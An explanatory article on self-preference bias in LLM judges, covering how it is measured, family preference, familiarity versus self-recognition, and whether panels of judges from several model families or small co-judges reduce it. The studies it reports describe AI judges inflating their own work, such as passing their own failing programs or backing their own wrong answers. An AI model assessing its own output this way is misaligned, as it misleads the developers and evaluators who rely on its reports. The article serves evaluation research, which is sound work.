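# Using panels of judges from several model families to reduce self-preference in automated evaluation

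## What is self-preference, and what is a panel of judges?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) prompted to score, compare or check a piece of output. The author of that output, called the candidate, can be a person, another model or the judge itself. Developers use LLM judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, spent $77.81 to have two models grade 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotation would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500.

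Self-preference is a model's tendency, when acting as a judge, to choose its own output more often than a neutral judge would. Suppose an editor has two equally good summaries of a news report, one written by a language model and the other by a human sub-editor. The editor gives the report and both summaries to the same model, without saying who wrote them, and asks which summary is better. A single verdict in favour of its own summary would be weak evidence of self-preference. But suppose the editor repeats the test with several hundred reports, each with an equally good pair of summaries, and the model picks its own three times out of four. A neutral judge would pick the model's summary about half the time, and the excess over that rate is self-preference.

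Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets that pair every article with a human-written summary. They had three models write more summaries of the articles, then had the same three models judge the summaries without being told who wrote each one.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

The editor's question is a pairwise comparison: the judge reads two texts and names the better one, or declares a tie. This format suits small differences because the judge sees both texts together. A known weakness is position bias, where the judge favours the text shown first (or, in some models, second). The usual precaution is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) counts a win only when the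 same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. Panickssery and colleagues instead average the judge's confidence over the two orders. The other drawback is the number of calls. Ten candidates make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and reversing the order doubles the calls.

A judge can also score one text at a time on a scale, commonly from one to five, so twenty candidates need only twenty calls per question. Because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or number, researchers can average the possible scores, weighted by probability, to get a finer score than the single digit the judge prints. For example, a judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 gives a score of 4.4. Zheng and colleagues point out that a scale may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge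 model changes.

Rubric-based evaluation breaks the verdict into yes/no checks. For the bridge report, the rubric might ask whether the summary gives the closing date and whether it contains a claim that the report lacks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses two different kinds of rubric. IFEval, a test of instruction-following, has criteria that a short program can verify, such as "no commas". HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and they range from factual accuracy to tone. Some are negative, so an answer loses points by meeting them. A rubric leaves the judge less discretion than a general question about quality and may therefore leave less room for favouritism, but the judge still has to decide whether the text meets each criterion.

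In any of these formats, the prompt can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest this for mathematics, where a judge without the correct solution may accept a wrong one.

Self-preference looks different in each evaluation format. In pairwise comparisons, a judge picks its own text more often than the quality warrants, and on a rating scale it gives its own text extra points. Under a rubric, it passes its own text on criteria that the text fails.

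### Self-preference, family preference and self-recognition

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants. A model that writes the best summary and then picks it has judged correctly. Papers do not consistently include this condition about quality. Panickssery and colleagues include it in their abstract, where human annotators consider the texts equally good, but they formally define self-preference only as a model favouring its own outputs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise defines the bias as favouring one's own outputs over those of other models. Other names for more or less the same thing are "self-enhancement bias", "egocentric bias" and "self-bias". The bias can also be negative, when a judge underrates its own work.

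*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) describes a real case in which a user asked for a list of blue items. OpenAI's GPT-4 explained that it could not see the objects around the user, then listed some common blue things. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo just gave a list. The human rater preferred the plain list, while GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues consider both answers high in quality and attribute the disagreement to policy and style. Another human might well have agreed with GPT-4, so researchers measure the bias as a rate over many pairs of answers.

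Family preference is a judge's tendency to favour output from other models in its own developer's line, as when a small Llama model from Meta favours the work of a larger Llama. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates this effect separately from self-bias and suggests that it arises because models with a common architecture or common training data might evaluate text in similar ways. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolate family preference by never having a judge grade text that it generated itself, so any extra support a judge gives a candidate from its own family must come from their family relationship.

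Model families don't have clear boundaries. Pombal and colleagues treat two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 as relatives, but note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train on similar data and often train one model on the outputs of another (distillation). A panel of judges from different companies may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. To test it, the experimenter shows the judge the same two summaries but asks which one it wrote instead of which one is better. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in a purely empirical sense, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself. They also treat self-recognition and self-preference as separate properties, because a model could favour its own text without being able to identify it.

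Wataoka and colleagues propose one way that could happen. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a given model to predict, and a model's own phrasing tends to have low perplexity for it. If judges reward low perplexity, they will favour familiar text in general, including their own. If self-preference instead depends on recognition, a judge that cannot recognise its own text has no reason to favour it. Familiarity would be harder to deal with, because a second model that easily predicts the same phrasing could favour the same text, even though it wrote neither of the texts being compared.

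### Where the bias does damage

Self-preference can easily matter on public leaderboards, because the gaps between models are small. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between neighbours in the top ten of one snapshot of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that relies on an LLM judge. A judge that gives one model two undeserved points could change the ranking.

Self-preference can build up in training. Developers use LLM judges to decide which of two answers is better, then train a model to produce answers like the preferred ones. If the judge favours its own style, the model learns that style along with the qualities that make an answer good. Pombal and colleagues warn that when the judge and the trained model are the same system, this can create a feedback loop in which the model improves according to its own preferences but not at the task.

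Self-preference can also affect decisions about people, such as hiring. Job applicants now use language models to polish their résumés, and employers use them to screen résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines this setting. An applicant who happened to use the employer's model could gain an advantage over an equally qualified one who wrote without help.

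### Panels and pooling rules

A panel is a set of two or more LLM judges whose separate verdicts a pooling rule combines into one. "Separate" means that every judge reads the same material and answers without seeing what the others answered. If the judges' scores for a text are *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, the panel's score is *f*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ), and the choice of *f* is the choice of pooling rule. The common rules are the majority vote, the mean and the median. They can disagree about the same verdicts, as the bridge summaries show. Suppose that the model that wrote one of the summaries sits on a panel with two other judges, and that all three score both texts from one to five:

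| | Model's summary | Sub-editor's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that wrote the model's summary | 5 | 2 |
| Second judge | 3 | 4 |
| Third judge | 3 | 4 |
| **Mean** | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| **Median** | 3 | 4 |

Two of the three judges prefer the sub-editor's summary, so it wins a majority vote. It also wins on the median but loses on the mean, which reflects the size of each judge's preference. The biased judge favors the other text by three points, while the other two judges each favor the sub-editor's by only one.

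A majority vote ignores how strongly each judge favours an answer, which protects the panel against one extreme judge. But if the other two judges on a panel of three split, the judge that favours its own text decides the outcome, however slight its preference. An odd number of judges always produces a majority on yes/no checks, whereas three judges who score from one to five can easily give three different scores, which leaves no majority.

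A panel can be used in two ways to reduce self-preference. One keeps a large, capable model as the main judge and adds small models that show little self-preference as co-judges, so that their votes offset the main judge's bias. Xu and colleagues tried this with two small Llama models beside each large judge. Under a majority vote, the main judge's verdict stands unless both co-judges vote against it. The small models aren't expected to be the best graders on the panel, but the method depends on their being neutral about authorship and on their votes carrying at least some information about quality.

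The other version has no main judge. Its members come from different developers, and each may favor its own family, but the hope is that these biases offset one another. In a simple case, suppose each of three judges adds 0.6 points to any text from its own family, and the panel takes the mean. A candidate with one judge from its family then gains 0.2 undeserved points, rather than the 0.6 that judge alone would give. If every candidate has exactly one such judge, they all gain the same 0.2 points and the bias does not affect the ranking. A candidate with no judge from its family, such as a human writer or a model from a fourth developer, is still at a 0.2-point disadvantage. This calculation assumes that judges are biased only toward their own families. If all three also preferred long and tidy answers, averaging would not reduce that preference.

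### Where the idea came from

Researchers have worried about self-preference for about as long as they have systematically studied LLM judges. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from the psychology of social cognition and compared the win rates that LLM judges and humans gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself one 25% higher. But these judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited to determine whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled study would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Others were less cautious, and by January 2024 the survey *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation*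 listed several reports of "egocentric bias" among the known faults of LLM judges.

Proposals to have models check one another followed almost immediately. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) describes two methods inspired by peer review among students. In the peer-rank method, every model is both contestant and reviewer. All reviewers start with equal weight, which is then recalculated from how well their own answers did, until the weights settle. The assumption is that good contestants make good reviewers, so the weakest models end up with almost no weight, which is close to the opposite of what a panel with small co-judges does. In the discussion method, two models read each other's reviews and try to agree. Their verdicts are then no longer separate, so this is not a panel in the sense used here. The best-known proposal for a panel with judges from several developers and a simple vote is *Replacing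 Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which proposed replacing the single large judge with a jury of smaller models from different families.

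## How is self-preference told apart from a correct judgement?

A strong model may pick its own text because that text is better, so a sound measure of self-preference needs some estimate of which text should have won. Four measures are common, and they can give very different results for the same judge.

### The raw gap in selection rates

The simplest measure needs no information about quality at all. For a judge *J*:

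raw gap = P(*J* picks its own text) − P(*J* picks the rival's text)

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, explain what is wrong with it by treating a judge's score for a text as the text's true quality plus a bias. Let δ be the lead in quality of the judge's own text over the rival's, and *b* the judge's bias towards itself. Then

P(*J* picks its own text) = σ(δ + *b*)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The verdicts depend only on the sum of δ and *b*, so they cannot reveal how much of it is bias. A fair judge (*b* = 0) whose answers lead by δ = 1 picks itself 73% of the time. A biased judge with *b* = 0.5 and no lead in quality picks itself 62% of the time, and the raw gap makes the fair judge look like the worse offender.

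The correction in *Beyond the Surface* is to subtract the rate at which an unbiased judge would have picked the same texts, averaged over all prompts:

corrected gap = E[σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)]

No unbiased judge is available, so the study uses the majority verdict of three models that are not under test (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as its "gold" judgement. Comparing a model's verdicts with the gold judgement can reverse the apparent direction of its bias. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. This was higher than the 50.0% Qwen received with Llama as the judge, which suggests that Qwen slightly favoured itself, but lower than the 54.5% from the gold judges, so Qwen had if anything underrated its own answers.

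The corrected gap still depends on how strong the rival model is, so the same judge looks fairer against a weak rival. With *b* = 0.5, the bias adds 12 percentage points to the judge's win rate when the two texts are equally good, but only 4 points when the judge's text leads by δ = 2.

Claims about panels are harder to test this way because the gold judgement itself comes from a panel of models from three developers. On 100 prompts answered by two Llama models, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. A new panel tested against this standard will score well partly because it resembles it, and the subtraction cancels any preference the two share. To show that a panel reduces bias, researchers need a standard from outside the models, such as human labels or tests that a program can run.

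### The gap among texts of equal quality

Another approach is to look only at texts that deserve to win, and to ask whether the judge recognises its own winners more often than other people's. Research on fairness calls this standard equal opportunity. For a pairwise judge:

equal-opportunity gap = P(*J* picks the better text | *J* wrote it) − P(*J* picks the better text | the rival wrote it)

If there are no ties, a judge that fails to pick the rival's better text has picked its own worse one. The gap is therefore *L* + *H* − 1, where *L* is how often the judge picks its own text when that text is better, and *H* is how often it does so when the text is worse. The gap is zero for a perfect judge (*L* = 1, *H* = 0), but also for a judge that flips a coin (*L* = *H* = 0.5). A panel could therefore remove the gap by voting at random, so a reported fall in bias means little unless the panel's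 accuracy is reported too.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separate the two kinds of self-preference on tasks with checkable answers: competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The study concentrates on comparisons in which exactly one answer is correct, and defines two rates, each averaged over the opponents:

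legitimate share = (times *J* picks its own correct answer) ÷ (times *J* picks its own answer)

harmful propensity = (times *J* picks its own wrong answer) ÷ (times *J*'s answer is the wrong one)

Harmful propensity is the same quantity as *H*. The legitimate share differs from *L* because it is the fraction of the judge's verdicts for itself that were right. Harmful propensity and the legitimate share can both be very high, as they are for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. When the model chose its own answer, it was right 97.3% of the time, but when its answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86.2% of the time. Both rates can be high because the model seldom gets a problem wrong when the opponent gets it right.

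More broadly, models that did better at a task were also more accurate judges of it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks, and more of their self-preference was legitimate. Harmful propensity also rose with ability, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. Chen, Wei and colleagues stress that 86% is far above the 55% of all comparisons in which Qwen2.5-72B chose itself. Part of that gap arises because the 55% includes problems that both models solved, where the sensible verdict is often a tie.

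*H* has a further weakness as a measure of bias, because it counts only questions that the judge itself got wrong, where its judgement is least reliable. A model that cannot solve an equation may well accept a wrong solution no matter which model wrote it.

### A control group for hard questions

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this directly. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, then find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to that reference. The judge compares each of the two inferior answers with the reference. If *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the inferior answer, the effect of authorship is

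Δ = *s*(the judge's own inferior answer) − *s*(another model's inferior answer)

The question is equally hard in both terms. If the judge errs only because of that difficulty, it should make the same mistake in both, and Δ should be about zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including both Chen papers and the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge assessed another model's inferior answer. The remaining 10.4% could be an effect of authorship. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

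The 89.6% reduction is an average over very different cases and does not apply to every judge. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong MMLU answers a 35.5% chance of winning, but only 0.3 points of this remained after comparison with the control. Qwen2.5-72B went from 62.0% to 19.3 points on the same questions, which is still a large bias. On MATH500 the average reduction was almost 99%, but this includes some reductions above 100%, because several judges favoured their own wrong answers *less* than other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B still had a bias of 20.0 points there, although on only 20 questions.

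In the most surprising result, GPT-4 was 17.8 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary of a CNN/Daily Mail news article than for another model's. This is hard to reconcile with the original finding, but there were only 59 such cases, and GPT-5, which is from the same model family as GPT-4, decided which summaries were inferior.

The control also casts some doubt on the remedy of having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful propensity fell when judges did this (from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500). With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent, and the Qwen models in particular seemed to favour their own answers more after reasoning.

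The matching is not perfect. Two answers can both lose to the reference while one is much worse than the other, and a stand-in written by a model from the judge's own family would hide some of the judge's preference for that family. Roytburg and colleagues checked stricter matches, including stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and found results consistent with the main ones.

If a judge backs its own wrong answer mainly because it cannot solve the problem, co-judges on the panel that can solve it will correct the verdict, and harmful self-preference (*H*) will fall. The panel would be more accurate, and a user might not care why. But the fall in *H* would not show that the panel had offset the judge's preference for its own work, and co-judges that found the problem just as hard would be little help however neutral they were. To tell whether the panel was offsetting that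 preference or only making up for the judge's lack of ability, a researcher would have to run it on the stand-in answers as well.

### The ratio of wrong passes

With yes/no criteria, researchers can ask how often a judge passes work that fails, and whether it does so more often for its own. The ratio that Pombal and colleagues use is

ratio = (wrong-pass rate on *J*'s own output) ÷ (average wrong-pass rate on unrelated models' output)

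where the wrong-pass rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family. A lenient judge that passes everybody's failures equally has a ratio of 1, so the measure does not confuse leniency with favouritism.

GPT-5's results show how the ratio can mislead. Pombal and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests, and asked each judge whether a program would pass each test. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, at 97%, but its ratio of 20.15 was by far the worst. It wrongly passed 128 of its own programs' 337 failures, or 38%. For programs by ten unrelated models, it wrongly passed 252 of 17,722 failures, an average of 1.9% across the models. The ratio is so large mainly because GPT-5 wrongly passed so few of the other models' failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrongly passed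 38% of its own failures, but its ratio was only 1.71 because it passed 22% of other models' failures.

The ratio of 20.15 is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.57 to 24.58. But its practical effect is modest. GPT-5's programs passed about 94% of the tests, so a judge that wrongly passed 38% of the rest would inflate the score by roughly 2 points. The ratio becomes unstable when there are fewer errors. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes out of 32, and its interval of 0.48 to 2.53 is compatible with no bias.

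Difficulty matters too, because a strong programmer's bugs are subtler. When Pombal and colleagues limited the comparison to 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5's ratio fell to 5.45. Hard cases therefore probably explain a good part of the original ratio, but GPT-5 was still several times more lenient towards its own failures than towards Claude's.

A panel can lower this ratio by passing fewer of the main judge's failures, but also by passing more of other models' failures, which makes the evaluation less accurate. For example, if a panel still passed 38% of GPT-5's failures but passed 19% of other models' failures instead of 1.9%, the ratio would fall from 20 to 2 even though wrong passes on other models' work had increased tenfold. Reports of a falling ratio should therefore include both rates.

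### Same candidate, different judges

The measures so far need labels or tests to establish quality. Awuni and colleagues don't need them because they hold the candidate fixed and change the judge. If a Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than other judges do, the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference, because every judge sees the same answers.

The experiment covers four families of open-weight models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). One judge from each family compared every pair of candidate families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. When the two orders produce different winners, the comparison counts as a tie.

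Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge family *j* gives candidate family *c*. Awuni and colleagues split it into parts:

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + γ(*j*, *c*)

Here *b*(*c*) is candidate *c*'s general strength as judged by all four judges, and γ(*j*, *c*) is the extra support specific to the pairing of judge *j* with candidate *c*. Family preference is γ(*f*, *f*), where judge and candidate both come from family *f*.

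If the results form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, the natural way to look for bias is to read along a row and see, for example, how much more the Qwen judge supports Qwen than it supports the other candidates.

row-wise score = *P*(*f*, *f*) − average of *P*(*f*, *c*) over the other candidates = 4⁄3 × [*b*(*f*) + γ(*f*, *f*)]

The row-wise score still depends on the candidate's strength. Each comparison awards exactly one point, so a judge's support for the four candidates always adds up to 2. The row-wise score is therefore the judge's selection rate for its own family on a different scale, which makes it equivalent to the raw gap. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' Bradley–Terry ability, a standard rating of strength calculated from wins and losses.

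Reading down a column instead removes the problem:

column-wise lift = *P*(*f*, *f*) − average of *P*(*j*, *f*) over the other judges = 4⁄3 × γ(*f*, *f*)

| Candidate family | Support from same-family judge | Average support from other judges | Row-wise score | Column-wise lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
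| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

(Scores and lifts are in percentage points; small mismatches are due to rounding.)

Qwen and Yi each give their own family the same 7.6-point lift as judges, but the row-wise score makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral because Qwen's answers win more often with every judge. The average lift over the four families is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

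Several checks support the direction of the effect more strongly than its size. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6 points. Across 72 variations of the analysis, the estimate was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1, and removing only the Qwen judge cut it from 6.7 to 3.7. Awuni and colleagues also had people label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266, and adjusting for their verdicts barely changed the estimated family effect. The estimate shrank by 61% when the analysis included how predictable each text was to the judge, which suggests familiarity as a possible cause.

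The column-wise lift is the best of these measures for family preference when there is no answer key, but it has two limits that matter for panels. First, the comparison judges are not neutral, since each favours its own family at the candidate's expense. This produces the factor of 4⁄3, and against a neutral judge the average lift would be nearer 5 points than 6.7. Second, and more seriously, if all four judges overrate the same style, the formula includes that bias in the candidate's strength, *b*(*c*). The γ terms for each candidate add up to zero across the judges by definition, so a panel with one judge from each family has no family preference on this measure, whatever tastes its members share.

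The experiment does show that the make-up of a panel affects which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four with panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates. The outcome differed from the balanced panel's in 18.5% of comparisons.

### Verdicts that depend on the order

Some judges were also very inconsistent. Overall, 55.4% of pairs got a different winner when the two answers swapped places. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

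Random error cannot explain why a judge's verdict changes more than 50% of the time when the two answers swap places. If a judge has a real preference for one answer and picks it with probability *p* in each order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. If a judge ignores content and picks the first answer with probability *q*, its verdicts differ with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is at least one half. Gemma's 78.8% would fit a judge that picks whichever answer comes first about 88% of the time.

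Counting reversed pairs as ties keeps position bias from being counted as family preference, but it also discards any family preference in those pairs. Among pairs with a consistent winner, the average lift was 21.1 points, three times the headline figure. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a better estimate, because the consistent pairs are a selected group that gives some judges more weight than others.

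An erratic judge can look impartial. If a developer replaces a consistent judge with a panel whose members choose mostly by the order of the answers, more pairs end as ties and the measured family preference falls, even though the panel's verdicts are a weaker guide to which answer is better. Anyone claiming that a panel reduced bias should report how often its verdicts reverse when the answers are swapped, as well as its accuracy.

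## Are smaller models less partial judges?

The argument for small co-judges is that larger models are better at recognising their own text, and models that recognise their own text tend to favour it. Smaller models should therefore be less partial, and their votes should dilute the main judge's bias. Xu and colleagues give this reason for pairing large résumé screeners with smaller models that have "weaker self-recognition". Each step has some supporting evidence, but also exceptions. The argument also assumes that a small model that doesn't favour its own text won't favour the main judge's text either.

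### Do larger models recognise their own text better?

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models could recognize their own summaries, shown either in pairs or one at a time. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those of humans and two other models. Llama 2, a small model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely identified a summary as its own, even when it was. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to identify any summary as their own.

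Llama 2's weak result may have little to do with authorship. Across the recognition and preference questions, it reversed its answer 89% of the time when the two summaries swapped places, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4. A model that chooses mostly by position will score close to 50% on any pairwise question.

The advantage of larger models also seems to depend on the kind of text. Panickssery and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) that used pairs of ten-sentence fables. GPT-3.5 recognised its own work more often than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 scored below 50%.

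### Does recognition cause the preference?

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether making models better at recognising their own text also makes them prefer it more. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summary in a pair, then tested them on 500 other articles. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. Training on one news dataset had a similar effect when the models were tested on the other.

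Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models, which scored 0.46 on average, where 0.5 would be a tie. This suggests that fine-tuning did not improve the models' summaries in a way that would justify a stronger preference for them. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing two summaries by length or number of vowels, and trained others to answer at random or always answer "1". The results for these models fell on the same line.

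This makes it less likely that something peculiar to the recognition training produced the link, but another explanation remains possible. Fine-tuning for recognition also made the models more confident in their pairwise answers. When a model gives the same answer in both orders, extra confidence moves its average score further from 50%. A mild existing preference for its own text could therefore grow alongside recognition without recognition causing it.

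The results for individual articles are mixed too. On the XSUM news dataset, Panickssery and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between a model's confidence that it wrote a summary and its confidence that the summary was better. After the models were trained on 500 XSUM examples, this correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

In another experiment, Panickssery and colleagues told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Llama 2 showed no clear effect, and neither did any of the models on the other dataset. Information about authorship can therefore sometimes change a verdict, but this doesn't show that judges infer authorship and act on it when the texts have no labels. The researchers accept that their correlation does not prove causation,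 and say that a proof would need tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist.

Later studies found the same link in newer models. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio of wrong passes was 1.88 for programs the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for their own programs they did not recognise. On IFEval, the ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09.

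Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their answers. The same models then compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When the judge's own answer was wrong, claiming to have written it correlated with preferring it (0.63). Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone. But when the judge reworded the rival's answer in its own style, both rose. Without a difference in style, the judge seemed to claim and favour the answer it agreed with.

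Asking a judge whether it wrote an answer may therefore partly measure whether it agrees with the answer. A judge that mistakes a broken program for a working one will pass it, and may also be more likely to label it as its own. This could explain some of the gap between 1.88 and 0.72 on LiveCodeBench.

### Familiarity as the rival explanation

Wataoka and colleagues argue that judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. They took 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, and had eight of the competing models judge the answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's, an equal-opportunity gap of 52 points.

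The smaller models were mostly far less biased toward their own answers. Vicuna-13B had a clear bias, but Vicuna-7B's was close to zero, and three other small models underrated their own answers. These results fit the argument for small co-judges, but a judge that guesses at random would also show no bias, and these models were weak even for 2023.

To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity for the judge, then compared the judge's choices in each group with people's. Four of the six judges tested this way favored the more predictable answer more than people did. For most of the judges, it made little difference whether one of the answers was their own. Every judge's own answers also had a lower average perplexity for that judge than other models' answers, as the familiarity explanation requires.

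GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight judges, but Wataoka and colleagues left it out of this analysis because they could not obtain its perplexity values. They added several newer Llama models, which also rewarded predictable text more than people did. But the dataset had no human ratings of those models' own answers, so they could not test whether this tendency explained the models' self-preference.

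Pombal and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing a judge's own output with about equally predictable output from other models. In the most predictable quarter of LiveCodeBench programs, the ratio of wrong passes was still 1.48, although a judge's own programs might have been the most predictable even within that quarter. The ratios were 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, so there was little or no bias left to explain. Awuni and colleagues found that predictability accounted for 61% of their family effect, which also suggests that familiarity is a large part of the cause, though probably not all of it.

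The two explanations lead to different predictions about a co-judge. If self-recognition causes self-preference, a co-judge of any size should be neutral towards the main judge's text, unless it mistakes that text for its own. Small models may be more prone to that mistake. Llama 2 could tell its own summaries from human ones but not from GPT-4's, so it might well mistake GPT-4's summary for its own when the alternative was a human one. Its weak self-recognition would then make it a worse co-judge.

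If familiarity causes self-preference, a co-judge may also favour the main judge's text, and whether it does depends more on how developers trained the two models than on their size. A small model trained on the main judge's output could be especially familiar with that judge's style and share much of its bias. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a panel could give each judge less weight on text it predicts easily, but they did not test this.

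### Does self-preference grow with size?

Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points. On a deliberately difficult sample, this method agreed with the groupings of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

They then measured how often a judge picked its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders. As a baseline, they measured how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when two other models had written the equally good answers. The judge's bias is the first rate minus the second. To test ability separately, they had each judge compare 100 pairs of answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

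The results for two families show how little size alone predicts:

| Judge | Parameters | Picks own answer | Baseline | Bias (points) | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2.0% | 8.0% | −6.0 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 59.8% | 41.8% | +18.1 | 78% |
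| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |

(Small mismatches are due to rounding.)

The smallest Llama had almost no bias, but it chose correctly only 51% of the time when one answer was clearly better. It picked the designated answer in both orders for fewer than 1% of pairs, which suggests that its verdicts depended almost entirely on position. The larger Llamas were better judges but more biased against their own answers. In the Gemma family, the smaller model favoured itself slightly more than the larger one.

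Some of the strongest models favoured themselves heavily. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, with 560 billion parameters, had a bias of 30.7 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of 22.6. But an earlier DeepSeek-V3 model, the same size as V3.2, had a bias of only 2.4 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against itself by 22.9 points. Yang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias, although they write that greater capability often comes with greater self-preference.

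Thirteen of the 20 models chose correctly on at least 80% of the clear pairs. Six of these favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four were biased against themselves by more than 8, and three were close to neutral. None of the four models with 12 billion parameters or fewer reached 80%, although with only 100 pairs per model, Gemma's 78% is not meaningfully different from 81%. Choosing small models for their neutrality would therefore have meant accepting weaker judges, even though three of the stronger models were also close to neutral.

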